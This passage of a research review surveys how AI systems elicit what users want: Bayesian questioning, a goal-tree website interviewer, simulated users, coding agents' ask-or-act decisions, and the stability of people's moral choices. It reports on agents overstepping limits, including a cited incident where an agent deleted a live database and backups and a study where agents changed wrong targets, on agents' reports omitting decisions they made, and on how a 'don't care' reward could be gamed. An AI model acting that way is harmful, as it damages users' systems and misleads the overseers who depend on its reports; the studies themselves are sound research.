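*Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) found that larger and more capable models update more consistently, at least before any training as assistants, so this part of the problem is shrinking. *From Drift to Coherence* (2026) examines a subtler fault, in which a model's probabilities drift as it reads its own earlier guesses. Those guesses add no information about the person, so a coherent questioner shouldn't expect to become more confident by rereading them. An interviewer may also state one probability and act on another, for example by reporting that it is unsure about payment and then building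 the checkout anyway. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) tests for this by comparing models' stated beliefs with their decisions.

BED-LLM avoids most of these faults by using the model only to predict how someone with a particular intent would answer a particular question. The rest is ordinary arithmetic. Choudhury and colleagues also tried the reverse, in which the model estimates the intent directly from each possible answer. In theory, both methods give the same gain. With GPT-4o, the reverse method found 70% of the animals, 55% of the celebrities and 26% of the other things, far below BED-LLM's results in the table.

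But arithmetic can only make the probabilities consistent with each other, and they also have to be right about people. In the yarn shop example, the builder assumed that an owner who wants reservations would say yes to "Do you want to sell online?" 60% of the time. A language model has to guess that figure, and so acts as a simulated user. If such owners nearly always say no, the question is far better than the model's guess implies, and correct arithmetic won't reveal the error. The GATE experiment gives reason for caution, because GPT-4's imitation of people failed on the moral task.

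If the builder keeps records of real interviews, those records could correct such guesses. *From Prompts to Posteriors* also recommends that a system write down its current beliefs and carry them from one conversation to the next. The owner could then open a new chat a week later and see that the builder is 85% sure she wants reservations only.

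## A website specified through a tree of choices

A website owner has dozens of features to settle, rather than one thing to find as in Twenty Questions, and may not know that most of those features exist. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) presents a system that plans an interview about them as a goal tree. The system takes a short request from someone who can't program, asks multiple-choice questions about one topic at a time, and turns the answers into a requirements document that a coding agent can build from.

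The researchers call the method Scalable Interactive Oversight. *Scalable oversight* is the problem of directing and checking AI systems that know more than the people in charge of them. Someone who can't write or check a professional specification may still be able to make the small decisions that go into one.

### From a request to a requirements document

Language models do everything except answer the questions:

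1. A model drafts the tree. The top level always has the same five branches: product overview, core functions, non-functional requirements (such as speed and security), user experience, and business rules. Each branch divides into narrower topics.
2. The system goes to the first unfinished topic at the bottom of the tree. It completes one branch before starting the next.
3. An interviewing model asks about that topic only. The user selects an option, ranks several, or answers "don't care" or "don't know", and adds a confidence between 0 and 1.
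4. Once the topic is settled, the model summarises what the user decided.
5. Another model reads the summary and rewrites the rest of the tree. It can add, remove or change topics, but it leaves finished ones alone.
6. Steps 2 to 5 repeat until no topics remain. A model then combines the summaries into the requirements document, with instructions not to add features.

After a "don't care", the interviewer skips the point or tries a different angle. A "don't know" means the question was too technical, so the interviewer explains it in simpler terms. When confidence is low, the interviewer explains more and gives stronger guidance.

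Unlike the trees in the Analytic Hierarchy Process, this tree has no weights. It only determines which questions the user gets and when. A branch with more topics will still get more attention, much as in the splitting bias.

One of the paper's examples starts with a request for a trustworthy Spanish-language news site for readers in Peru and the rest of Latin America. The first topic is how to position the site. The model's first question is which readers matter most: professionals who follow public affairs, politically engaged young people, or general readers who are tired of clickbait. The user ranks the professionals first, the general readers second, and the young people third, with a confidence of 0.8. The second question is where most of the resources should go: data journalism, investigations, expert analysis, or comparisons between countries. The user picks data journalism, with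 a confidence of 0.9.

When the topic is finished, the summary describes a site that interprets the news through data and includes a slogan, "Verifiable truth. Every story backed by data." The system then updates the tree and deletes the next topic, market analysis.

The user's answers came from a requirements document that the interviewer couldn't see, based on the website of *La República*, a Peruvian newspaper. The document lists data journalism as one of four main functions, alongside news channels (including sport and entertainment), live video, and a fact-checking service. The question about resources didn't offer any of the other three. The user had named data journalism as a priority, but the summary defined the whole site by it. Later topics could still have corrected this, since the tree already listed fact-checking under another branch.

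### Hidden requirements from real websites

The researchers built their test cases from real websites. Each pairs a detailed requirements document with a short, vague request. The simulated user has the document, and the interviewer sees only the request. At the end, a language model compares the interviewer's document with a list of requirements taken from the hidden one. A requirement scores 1 if the interviewer's document states it, 0.5 if the description lacks detail, and 0 if it is missing. The average is roughly the share of hidden requirements met. In one case, for a tool that monitors website loading speed around the world, one part of the hidden document had nine requirements. Four scored 1, three scored 0.5 and two scored 0, for an average of 0.61.

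This score does not penalize features that nobody wanted. A document that gave the yarn shop both reservations and a full checkout would get full marks for reservations, and longer documents generally have more chances to mention a hidden requirement. In another example, the user chose Alipay from three payment methods, and the final document listed five. The researchers present this as expertise added to the user's preference, and they may well be right.

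These are the reported averages, with an ordinary conversation as the baseline:

| Model | Ordinary conversation | Tree of choices | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.503 | 0.670 | 33% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.565 | 0.618 | 9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.359 | 0.554 | 54% |

The paper was retitled *Steering LLMs to Assist Humans via Scalable Interactive Oversight* for ICML, a major machine-learning conference, and the abstracts of both versions give only the 54% figure.

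Gemini's gain is so large mainly because its baseline, an ordinary conversation with the user, scored so low. Gemini's command-line coding tool, which wrote a document without asking the user anything, scored higher, at 0.464. The tree's gain over the command-line tool is 19%.

Most of the reported averages equal the plain mean of the scores for the document's five parts, but those for the three baselines and for Gemini with the tree do not. With the plain mean, the tree raises Gemini's score from 0.403 to 0.528 (31%) and GPT-5's from 0.569 to 0.670 (18%). These gains are considerably smaller than those in the headline result.

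### What people thought of the websites

The researchers also had Claude Opus 4.5 build websites from the documents, some produced with the tree and others by a baseline that asked no questions. The tree raised the finished sites' score from 0.338 to 0.656 when the same model judged them, and from 0.453 to 0.520 when people did.

The scores given by the language model nearly doubled, while those given by people rose by 15%. Part of the difference may be because people scored only the sites that ran successfully. The model may also have given credit for features in the code that a visitor wouldn't notice. People's scores are probably the better guide to what a website owner would get, and they show a small improvement.

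Only one real person, a non-expert, tested the interview itself, working through ten cases with GPT-5. After every three topics, GPT-5 wrote a document from the answers so far, and the scores rose as the interview went on. That is a good sign, but the test didn't compare the interview with any other method. The person also worked from requirements the researchers supplied, so the test didn't show whether the system can find out what people themselves want.

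In one of these conversations, about the tool that monitors loading speed, the model asked how to define "slow" and offered options such as "time to first byte". The person answered, "Don't understand." The model then asked three simpler questions, each with a recommended option, and the person chose "recommended" for two of them. That is a sensible answer from someone with no opinion, but the document then records the model's judgment as the person's preference.

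### Whether the tree or the question format helps

The researchers compared versions of the system on the first two parts of the document to see whether multiple-choice questions help even without a tree. On the second part, core functions, multiple-choice questions alone improved the score by 4.7% over ordinary conversation. With a tree that a small model, o4-mini, kept up to date, the improvement was 11.7%. This suggests the tree matters more than the question format.

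But the baseline for core functions in this comparison is 0.576, while the main results give 0.676 for what seems to be the same condition. If the higher figure is right, most or all of the improvement disappears.

### Training an interviewer to avoid "don't care"

Training an interviewer normally requires someone who can judge the finished document, which a non-expert can't do. The researchers therefore tried a reward based only on the user's answers:

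reward = −("don't care" answers ÷ all answers)

If the user says "don't care" to three questions out of ten, the reward is −0.3. The researchers used this reward to train a smaller model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, on product overview and core functions. They also tried adding two rewards based on the hidden requirements, one for the finished document and one for each topic that improved coverage.

| Training | Score with the models used in training | Score with GPT-5 updating the tree and writing the document |
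|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 0.532 | 0.616 |
| "Don't care" penalty | 0.536 | 0.629 |
| Penalty plus both other rewards | 0.559 | 0.659 |

The penalty alone had little effect. With the models used in training, it improved the two parts of the document that the interviewer had trained on, but two of the other three got worse. The additional rewards helped more, but they require the hidden document, which real users don't have.

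A model can also avoid "don't care" answers without learning anything about the user. Nearly everyone would say yes to "Should the site be easy to use?", so the question yields almost no information, but it isn't penalised. Because the reward is a proportion, an interview that stops after one such question gets the highest possible score. Training did shorten the interviews, which the researchers interpret as efficiency. The document scores mostly support this interpretation, but the reward would favour shorter interviews even if they were no more efficient.

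"Don't know" answers aren't penalised. An interviewer could therefore score better by replacing a question the user doesn't care about with one she can't understand. It could also word the options so that she feels she ought to have an opinion. And it would learn to avoid questions that matter a lot to one shop owner in five and not at all to the rest.

A "don't care" answer is often useful because it leaves the builder free to choose. A better reward would score the interviewer on what each answer reveals, minus a small penalty for the user's time. A question that reveals nothing would then lower the interviewer's score, whatever the user answered.

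The signal is also much cleaner in simulation than it would be with people. The simulated user must say "don't care" about anything outside the hidden document, so the penalty steers the interviewer towards the list that determines its score. A real person might say "don't care" because she is tired or hasn't thought about the question yet.

### How an early misunderstanding spreads

The researchers warn that accumulated preferences could amplify an early misunderstanding, so that the system settles firmly on the wrong goal. They also say the method isn't intended for safety-critical work.

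Suppose the interviewer asks the yarn shop's owner whether she wants to sell online, and she says yes because she is thinking of reservations. The summary records online sales, and the rewritten tree gains topics for payment, delivery and returns. When the interviewer asks which countries she wants to ship to, "none" isn't among the options, so she picks her own country. That answer fits the summary and makes the mistake look like a considered decision. The final document is detailed and consistent, but it describes an online shop that ships orders, when she wanted to take reservations.

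This error changes which questions come next, unlike small independent errors that accumulate over many choices. The confidence ratings don't help catch it, since she was confident that she wanted to sell online. The system also leaves finished topics alone, so it is unlikely to return to the original mistake by itself.

One remedy is to let the user see and edit the tree. *Interactive Reasoning* (Pang, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents Hippo, a tool that displays a language model's reasoning as a tree of topics. Users can change, add or delete topics, even after the tree is complete. An early version stopped at every topic for confirmation, but people quickly lost patience, so the final version stops only when the model needs clarification. In a study, 16 participants reported significantly more control with Hippo than with a simpler editable display. The yarn shop owner might miss a wrong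 assumption inside a question about shipping, but she would probably notice a new topic called "delivery".

### Asking questions in order of dependence

Scalable Interactive Oversight takes topics in the order the model listed them, so a question can come up before the decision it depends on. Liao, Liao and Zhao (2026), in *Prism*, give the example of a trip-planning assistant that asks about activities before the user has settled on a destination. It may then suggest something impractical, such as diving in Okinawa in December.

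The Prism system arranges questions in layers. The first layer contains questions that don't depend on any other answer, and Prism presents them together in one table. The second layer contains questions that depend on the first, and so on. To find the dependencies, GPT-4o proposed prerequisites for each part of 429 common kinds of request, and people checked them by looking for counterexamples. For the yarn shop, "Should customers pay on the site?" would come before any question about refunds, because if she says no, the refund questions are unnecessary.

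On requests with such dependencies, Prism's questions conflicted logically in 11.5% of cases. With the same underlying model, the rate was 30.0% for the best of three earlier methods and 51.5% for one that asked everything in parallel. Prism also needed an average of 1.6 rounds of questions, while the best earlier method needed 6.1. But Prism covered only 60% of the details that users had in mind, slightly more than the 57% that the earlier method covered.

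In a study, 20 people finished tasks in 34.8% less time with Prism than with Mistral-Interact, which asks its questions one after another. Each person used four systems, apparently always in the same order and with Prism first. The researchers also recorded brain activity as a measure of mental effort, and it increased from the first system to the last, but tiredness could also have caused that increase.

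### Users who discover what they want

The simulated website owner starts with a complete requirements document, so the interviewer only has to elicit what is in it. Kim and colleagues designed DiscoverLLM for people who can't yet say what tone they want in an essay. DiscoverLLM assumes that users discover much of their intent along the way.

Its simulated user has a tree of intents that become more specific, for example from "includes an animal" to "includes a pet" to "includes a cat". At first the user knows only a few broad intents and can't mention the others. The user discovers a more specific one when the assistant asks about it directly or shows a draft that satisfies it. After seeing enough near misses, such as dogs and rabbits, the user may also realise that the pet should be a cat.

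In training, the assistant gets one point for each newly discovered intent and loses up to one point if its reply is too long. This avoids one problem with the "don't care" penalty, because a question with an obvious answer earns no points when it reveals no new intent.

The simulated users often needed to see examples. An untrained Llama model instructed to help users discover their intent mainly asked clarifying questions that the users couldn't answer, and it did worse than without the instruction. An untrained Qwen model with the same instruction offered concrete options and mostly did better.

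The evidence from real people is weaker. In the 75-person study, 84% of those who used the trained model rated the interaction at least 8 out of 10, compared with 80% for the untrained model and 72% for the untrained model with instructions. If the three groups were equal in size, the difference between 84% and 80% is one person.

DiscoverLLM also assumes that intents only become more specific. Kim and colleagues checked this in the 75 conversations and found a genuine change of mind in only four. But the sessions lasted about 15 minutes, and someone planning a website has weeks to reconsider.

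A further assumption, which is harder to check, is that the assistant can't create new intents, because the simulated user can discover only those already in its tree. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that real users may form their intent entirely during the conversation, which gives the assistant more influence over it. The simulated owner of the news site chose data journalism because it was in the hidden document, but a real owner might have chosen it because it sounded serious.

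### Simulated users compared with real ones

Almost all the evidence for the tree of choices comes from simulated users, and several studies from 2026 show how much those can differ from people. Zhou and colleagues had 451 people play customers and found that the same service agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and up to 77.8% with simulated users. About 29% of people's messages were short, compared with 1% of GPT-4o's. In a small follow-up, instructions based on these findings made a simulated user more realistic in some ways but less realistic overall.

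*Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (Liu, Yun and colleagues, 2026) compared 1,000 real chatbot conversations with simulated ones about the same tasks. Real users wrote an average of 150 words per conversation, while GPT-5.2, playing a user with a detailed background, wrote 2,102. Simulated users also revealed more about themselves and gave much more positive feedback.

Closed questions remove some of these differences, because a user who can only choose an option can't write too much, but the choices can still differ. When the website researchers gave people a hidden document and an unfinished interview, two people chose the same answer only 72.2% of the time. DeepSeek R1, which played the user in the main experiments, matched people's answers 67.7% of the time, even though the researchers scored it only on questions where the people had agreed. They had chosen it because Claude and GPT-5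 couldn't play a non-expert convincingly and wouldn't say "don't care" or "don't know".

The differences matter even more when the simulated user is used to train the interviewer. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) trained copies of one small assistant with different simulated users, then had 283 people compare the assistants on writing tasks. Training with a language model role-playing a user raised the assistant's score with that simulated user from 68.5 to 88.5 out of 100, but people preferred this assistant to the untrained one 50.6% of the time, which is no better than chance. An assistant trained with a model that had learned from real users' messages won 58.1% of the time. Using a larger role-playing model brought no significant improvement.

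All of the scores for the "don't care" training come from simulations, so its small gains might not carry over to people either.

More varied simulated users may help. *Don't Guess, Just Ask* (2026) bases its simulated developers on types found in real coding sessions, including the "Vague Requester" and the "Mind Changer". But they also answer from a complete requirements document.

*Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) measures how many missing details an assistant recovers, but only with simulated users, because nobody knows exactly what real people leave out of a request. In its human study, people try to get an image that matches a photograph, and the researchers compare the two. A similar test for websites could show people an existing site and have them answer questions until the system builds a copy. Researchers could then directly measure how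 closely the copy matches the original, but the participants would be working towards somebody else's website.

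## Coding agents that can stop and ask

A *coding agent* is a language model that edits files and runs commands on its own. Unlike the website interviewer, which exists to ask questions, it can start work as soon as it receives a request. If the request is incomplete, the agent can ask a *clarifying question*, guess what the user meant, or refuse.

This problem first arose in search. Someone who types "dinosaur" might want pictures, a film or a museum. A page of links can cover all three, but a conversational assistant often returns only one result. In 2019, Aliannejadi and colleagues published Qulac, a dataset of more than 10,000 clarifying questions and answers about 198 search topics. *Evaluating Mixed-initiative Conversational Search Systems via User Simulation* (2022) describes how crowd workers wrote the questions, which workers then answered as if they had one particular need. In an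 idealised test, asking one good question improved the accuracy of the top result by more than 170%. A successor, ClariQ, added topics that need no clarification, so a system could also fail by asking an unnecessary question.

*ConvAI3* (2020), which introduced ClariQ, describes how Rao and Daumé (2018) ranked possible questions about Stack Exchange posts by how useful the answers would be. They measured usefulness as the value of information, an idea from decision theory that also gives a rule for when to ask.

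### The ask-or-act rule

Applied to a single interruption, the trade-off between effort and mismatch means that an agent should ask if:

expected loss if it acts now − expected loss if it acts on the answer > cost of asking

The cost includes the user's time, her lost concentration, and any drop in how carefully she checks the result afterwards.

Suppose an agent building the yarn shop's site thinks there is a 70% chance that the owner wants reservations only and a 30% chance that she wants customers to pay online. A wrong guess means 90 minutes of rework. Answering a question takes her 2 minutes and, as before, she answers wrongly 15% of the time.

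Acting now: 0.30 × 90 = 27 minutes

Acting on her answer: 0.15 × 90 = 13.5 minutes

Loss avoided: 27 − 13.5 = 13.5 minutes

Asking saves far more than the 2 minutes it takes. Now suppose the agent is just as unsure whether to show opening hours in 12-hour or 24-hour format, which takes a minute to change. Even a perfect answer would save only 0.30 × 1 = 0.3 minutes, so the agent should pick a format and carry on. The two questions have the same information gain, but a mistake about payment takes 90 times as long to fix.

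A question also helps only if its answer could change what the agent does. If the shop's sales records reduce the chance that she wants online payment to 10%, acting without asking still has an expected loss of 9 minutes. But even if she then answers "payment", there is a 61% chance that she wants reservations, because she is more likely to misread the question than to want payment. The agent should build the same site whatever she answers, so asking doesn't help. It would need a question that she is less likely to misread, perhaps one that shows her a checkout page.

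### Questions that would change the program

Fang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CONTRA*, test directly whether an answer would change what the agent builds. Say a user asks for a function that sorts customers' names. A language model drafts possible questions, such as whether capital letters should affect the order, and writes two plausible answers to each. It drops any question that has nothing to do with the program's behaviour or that the request already answers. For each remaining question, CONTRA takes four steps:

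1. It writes three programs that follow the first answer and three that follow the second.
2. It runs all six on at least seven shared inputs.
3. It accepts an output for one of the answers if at least two of that answer's three programs agree on it.
4. It keeps the question if the two answers lead to different accepted outputs on any input.

The order of "anna" and "Bea" depends on how the program treats capitals, so the agent may ask about it. It won't ask which sorting method to use, because every correct method puts the names in the same order. Requiring two programs to agree makes it less likely that a bug in one of them will look like a real difference. The agent then asks up to five of the remaining questions, one at a time, skipping any that earlier answers have settled. TiCoder also runs candidate programs, but uses yes-or-no questions about tests to choose between them.

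Fang and colleagues tested CONTRA on a benchmark of 419 incomplete and 80 complete programming requests, which lists the questions that each incomplete request calls for. Averaged over four models, 45% of CONTRA's questions matched the list, and they covered 38% of it. When the models chose their own questions, 42% matched, but they covered only 19% of the list.

These better questions led to only slightly better programs. Gemini 3.1 Pro's final programs were correct 57.3% of the time with CONTRA and 56.1% when it decided for itself. For GPT-5.5, the figures were 64.6% and 62.5%. The models may often guess correctly when they don't ask, and they can still write a faulty program after getting the right answer.

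Like TiCoder, CONTRA compares only outputs, and only on the inputs it runs. It also covers only part of the ask-or-act rule, since it shows that an answer would change the program but not how much harm a wrong guess would do.

### How many questions help

Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026), in *Asking What Matters*, trained a small model called CLARITI to ask about bug reports. They took 500 real reports from SWE-Bench Verified, a standard test of coding agents, and had GPT-5 rewrite each one with some information left out. A questioning model could ask one batch of questions before work began. GPT-5 played the user and answered from the original report, and then a separate coding agent tried to fix the bug. A fix counted only if it passed all the project's tests. These are the results on 250 of the reports:

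| Who asked the questions | Average number of questions | Bugs fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | 22.4% |
| GPT-5 nano | 5.2 | 29.6% |
| GPT-5 | 5.1 | 35.6% |
| CLARITI | 3.0 | 36.8% |
| Nobody, but the agent had the complete report | 0 | 41.6% |

CLARITI led GPT-5 by only three bugs, so the two performed about equally well, but CLARITI asked roughly two fewer questions per report. It also regained three quarters of the success lost to missing information.

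CLARITI's training rewarded questions that were specific to the report, not already answered in it, answerable by the user, and about information that helps fix bugs. To find out which information helps, the researchers compared the agent's success on 700 reports with different omissions. Error messages and other signs of what went wrong seemed to help most, although the uncertainty ranges overlapped. They also argue that the details people most often leave out are not the most useful ones, but they give conflicting figures for how often each kind is missing.

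A question counted as answerable if the original report contained the answer. Users can usually say which version of Python they have, but not the order in which a program's internal components run. In one case, a documentation tool was adding stray spaces to PDF files. CLARITI asked for a screenshot, an example that reproduced the problem, and version numbers. GPT-5 also asked whether the spaces were explicit or "TeX glue", a typesetting detail that few users would know how to check.

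CLARITI's advantage probably comes mainly from what it asks about. It asked about error information in 26% of its questions, compared with 10% for GPT-5. Its questions were no easier to answer, since the original report contained answers to only about 37% of either model's questions. CLARITI therefore got roughly one answer per bug from its three questions.

When the researchers removed the reward for answerable questions, success fell to 24.4%. They blame this on unanswerable questions filling the coding agent's context with useless text. But the share of answerable questions fell only from 37% to 34%, so something else probably contributed.

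Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, varied the question limit. Their agents handled customer requests for a shop and an airline, and a separate model could ask the simulated customer a question after each of the agent's actions. As the limit increased from zero, the success rate rose from about 15% to over 21%. At higher limits the rate levelled off or fell, most clearly on the airline tasks.

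Deng and colleagues give two reasons for this. Later questions tend to repeat old ground, and each exchange adds text to the record the agent works from, which can distract it without telling it anything new about the task. They didn't test this explanation separately, but it fits the number of steps the agents took. As the limit rose from 6 to 16, total steps, including questions, fell from 26.5 to 23.6, because good answers saved the agents from pointless actions. At higher limits, the number of steps rose again without any increase in success.

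A well-chosen set of questions can be much smaller than the limit of 16. Deng and colleagues trained a small model to ask questions that raised the probability of the customer's true goal, and its average fell from 4.2 questions per task to 1.3. The agent succeeded on 17.8% of tasks with the trained model's help, compared with 14.9% with the same model before this training and 15.4% without any questions. The trained model also helped four other agents, and the average success rate for all five rose from 23.6% to 27.3%.

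How often an agent interrupts the user matters, as well as how many questions it asks. In *ClarEval*, Li, Wu and Chang (2026) made three incomplete versions of each of 750 programming problems by removing the goal, removing a technical requirement, or replacing an exact term with a vague one. Eleven agents then questioned a scripted user, taking on average between 1.5 turns (GPT5-Coder) and 2.4 turns (Qwen2.5-Coder) to obtain a missing requirement. GPT5-Coder tended to put its questions in one message, while Qwen2.5-Coder might ask about the type of data and wait for the answer before asking about the sort order.

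This average leaves out requirements that the agent never obtained, so it makes agents that give up early look better than they are. Aider, a coding tool running on GPT-5, averaged 1.6 turns but recovered only 40% of the missing requirements, compared with 95% for GPT5-Coder. Grouping questions works only when they don't depend on each other, so Prism asks its questions in layers.

GPT-4o did worst when a term was vague, solving 6.7% of the problems, compared with about 10% when the goal or a requirement was missing and 89% after clarification. An agent may notice a missing sort order, but "clean up the list" looks like a complete instruction.

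### When to ask

In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) measured how the value of an answer changes as work proceeds. They gave agents 84 tasks with information missing and prevented them from asking for it. They then supplied the information at 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the number of actions the agent usually took with full instructions, in a message that began, for example, "By the way, I should have mentioned". In other runs, the agent had the information from the start or never got it. The study used four models and more than 6,000 runs.

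The missing information was the goal (what to deliver), the input (which data to use), a constraint (a rule or limit), or the context. The table shows the percentage of tasks in which at least one of three attempts succeeded. MCP-Atlas has short tasks that use outside tools and take 6 to 20 actions, and SWE-Bench Pro has code repairs that take up to 121 actions.

| What was missing | Never told | Told at 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% | Told from the start |
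|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal, MCP-Atlas | 40 | 78 | 50 | 44 | 39 | 39 | 80 |
| Input, MCP-Atlas | 33 | 46 | 36 | 36 | 32 | 25 | 57 |
| Goal, SWE-Bench Pro | 46 | 86 | 81 | 67 | 81 | 71 | 83 |
| Input, SWE-Bench Pro | 63 | 100 | 92 | 79 | 79 | 75 | 83 |
| Constraint, SWE-Bench Pro | 56 | 81 | 74 | 74 | 74 | 68 | 81 |

On MCP-Atlas, learning the goal 10% of the way through was almost as good as knowing it from the start. By 30% most of the benefit had gone, and by 70% all of it had. Information about the input helped less, but a small benefit lasted until about halfway. Constraints made no difference, and even agents that knew them from the start succeeded only 12% of the time. Too few tasks had missing context to draw a conclusion about it.

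Gulati and colleagues explain the decline by how much work already depends on the missing information:

value of the answer now ≤ value at the start × (1 − share of actions so far that depended on it)

If 60% of the agent's actions so far assumed that the yarn shop needed a checkout, the owner's correction helps at most 40% as much as it would have at the start. A goal affects nearly everything from the first action, while the shop's opening hours affect only the pages that show them.

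The formula assumes that nobody can undo earlier actions. Code is fairly easy to rewrite, which may be why late information still helped on SWE-Bench Pro. According to the paper's abstract, information of any kind that arrives after the midpoint leaves the agent worse off than never asking. The detailed results mostly contradict this, since all three kinds of information in the table still helped on SWE-Bench Pro at the 90% point. Each row covers only 18 to 31 combinations of task and model, so small differences mean little. On a third benchmark, which simulates office work, agents succeeded at most 29% of the time even with full instructions, and timing made little difference to success.

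An agent can also ask too early. Liu and colleagues found that the answer is often in the project itself, so the agent should read the project first. It should then settle the goal before it builds anything, and leave questions about particular data until a little later.

### Asking, guessing and refusing

In *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested agents on 69 kinds of operations work, such as deleting old branches of code, rolling back releases and silencing alerts. Mistakes in this work can do serious damage. In a 2026 incident they cite, an agent reportedly working on a test environment deleted a company's live database and its backups.

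The researchers wrote 32 versions of each instruction. The versions differed in how clearly they stated the action, how exactly they identified its target, and whether a mistake would stay contained or affect a shared or live system. The agents could act without getting permission for each step. The last column shows how often an agent that acted changed the wrong thing or did more than the task required:

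| Agent and model | Acted | Asked | Refused | Overstepped when it acted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCode with DeepSeek-v4 | 83.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% | 56% |
| OpenCode with Codex-5.1-mini | 57.5% | 10.5% | 2.5% | 56% |
| Codex with Codex-5.1-mini | 48.1% | 31.8% | 0.2% | 68% |
| OpenCode with Haiku 4.5 | 47.7% | 38.3% | 2.2% | 58% |
| Claude Code with Haiku 4.5 | 48.4% | 44.5% | 0.0% | 56% |

In most of the other runs, the agent only analysed the problem or described a plan. The same model asked three times as often in Codex as in OpenCode, perhaps because Codex gives it an explicit way to ask.

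Agents asked more often as the target became less clear, but vagueness about the action had a less regular effect. Across the four levels from clearest to vaguest, Claude Code asked in 30%, 34%, 63% and 50% of runs. Ji and colleagues explain that when the target is unclear, the agent can list the old branches and ask which one the user means, but a very vague request gives it nothing specific to ask about, so it guesses or stops. The guesses were often bad, and the share of agents' actions that were correct and stayed within bounds fell from 68% when the instruction named the target exactly to 9% when the target was vaguest.

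The possible damage hardly affected the agents' behaviour. They acted in 65.5% of runs when a mistake would stay contained and in 64.0% when it could affect a shared or live system. Under the ask-or-act rule, the greater possible loss should have made them ask more often in the second case, even when they had little doubt.

Gulati and colleagues also let three models ask questions freely in 300 sessions of simulated office work. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23%, and Gemini 3 Flash in none. On average, GPT-5.2 asked its first question 43% of the way through and Claude 50%, which is late for a question about the goal. Newer models have replaced all three and may behave differently.

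### Real sessions

*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who had agreed to publish their logs. Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification in about 3% of turns, where a turn is one prompt and the agent's response to it. Users interrupted it in 4.5% of turns and pushed back in 45.7%, by correcting the agent, rejecting its work or reporting a failure.

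A rate of 3% isn't necessarily too low, because the median turn lasted about 20 seconds and many prompts leave nothing to ask about. Sessions averaged about 13 prompts, so 3% of turns is roughly two such stops in every five sessions.

Clarifying questions couldn't have prevented all the pushback either. In one session, a user asked the agent to update a README file, which introduces a project, but the agent started running installation commands. The user interrupted and repeated the request word for word. The request was already clear, so the agent had no reason to ask.

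The sample consists of early adopters of one logging tool, and about 16% of the sessions come from that tool's own code. Baumann and colleagues also note that an earlier study by Anthropic, which makes Claude Code, found that the agent stopped much more often.

### How products ask

According to Anthropic's developer documentation, Claude calls a tool named AskUserQuestion to show the user multiple-choice questions when a task has several valid approaches. It does this especially often in plan mode, where it explores the project and proposes a plan before changing any code. Asking at this stage fits the timing results, because the agent can look for answers in the files first and still ask before much work depends on a guess.

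Anthropic's documentation distinguishes these questions from requests for permission. Claude may need permission to delete a file, whereas a clarifying question might ask which database a new project should use. In both cases, work stops until the user replies, however long that takes. If the yarn shop owner has gone home for the night, asking delays the work until morning.

Spring AI Community's *AskUserQuestionTool*, a version for developers who use the Spring AI toolkit, allows up to ten questions at once, each with two to four options. Users can also answer in their own words. The yarn shop owner could have typed "none" when the interviewer asked which countries she wanted to ship to and didn't list that option.

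An agent can only ask about gaps it has noticed, but its plan can also show the user where it guessed without realising it. In SWE-chat, presenting a finished plan made up only 0.1% of the agents' actions but was the last action before 14.7% of interruptions. Many users apparently read the plan, saw something wrong, and stopped the agent before it changed any code.

Fang and colleagues built an add-on for Claude Code that lists such guesses after the work is done. Across 40 small tasks, it found 262 decisions, 116 of which were missing from the agent's own report. In a demonstration, the agent added support for a compression format to a software library. The feature needed a newer version of another component than the library required, but the agent didn't mention this in its report. Listing the decisions took 90 seconds and cost $0.17. A list like this helps with choices that are easy to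 reverse, such as the format of the opening hours, but it comes too late to stop an agent from deleting a database.

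## The same kidney decision asked on ten days

When a coding agent asks a question, it acts on the answer it gets. If the user would have answered differently the next morning, that answer is weaker evidence of the user's intent than it seems. Few of the experiments so far measured *response stability*, which is how often a person gives the same answer to a repeated question.

In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) tested whether people make the same choices about kidney transplants when asked again on different days. Participants saw two fictional patients and chose which should get the only available kidney. They made 60 of these choices per session, in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six of the choices appeared in every session, once per session in the first study and twice in the second. The researchers swapped the patients' positions and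 shuffled the order of their features to make the repeats harder to recognise.

They designed three of the six choices to be easy and three to divide people. This is one of the disputed pairs from the second study:

| | Patient A | Patient B |
|---|---|---|
| Years of life gained | 10 | 20 |
| Elderly dependents | 1 | 0 |
| Years on the waiting list | 5 | 3 |
| Weekly hours of work afterwards | 20 | 40 |
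| Weight | Underweight | Obese |

Patient A got 53% of the choices and patient B got 47%.

The researchers analysed only people who had given at least 300 answers, which left 19 of the 30 recruits in the first study and 52 of the 82 in the second. A person's stability on a pair was the share of times they chose whichever patient they picked more often. In the second study, stability averaged at least 99% on each easy pair and 86% to 88% on the disputed ones. Only 5 of the 52 people gave the same answer every time on all six pairs. In the first study, only one pair really divided people, and stability on it was 90%.

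These percentages are less impressive than they look, because the lowest possible score is 50%. Someone who tossed a coin for all 20 presentations of a pair would score about 59% on average. If a person picks one patient 86% of the time and each answer is independent, any two of their answers will disagree about a quarter of the time:

2 × 0.86 × 0.14 = 0.24

A larger study with a similar design, *Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025), found much the same. It involved 404 people, three to five sessions and eight features per patient. On average, people changed their answer to a repeated choice 6% to 20% of the time, and more often when the choice involved more trade-offs.

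### Why people changed their answers

The evidence is mostly against inattention as the reason people changed their answers. Boerstler and colleagues threw out every session in which someone failed an attention check, such as a choice involving a patient who would lose a decade of life from the transplant. In the second study, a window asked people to confirm each choice, and they went back less than 2% of the time on the repeated pairs, so accidental choices explain little of the inconsistency. People also took longer when they went against their usual choice, whereas careless answers would more likely have been quick. For the pair in the table, the unusual answers took 13.7 seconds on average and the usual ones took 9.1.

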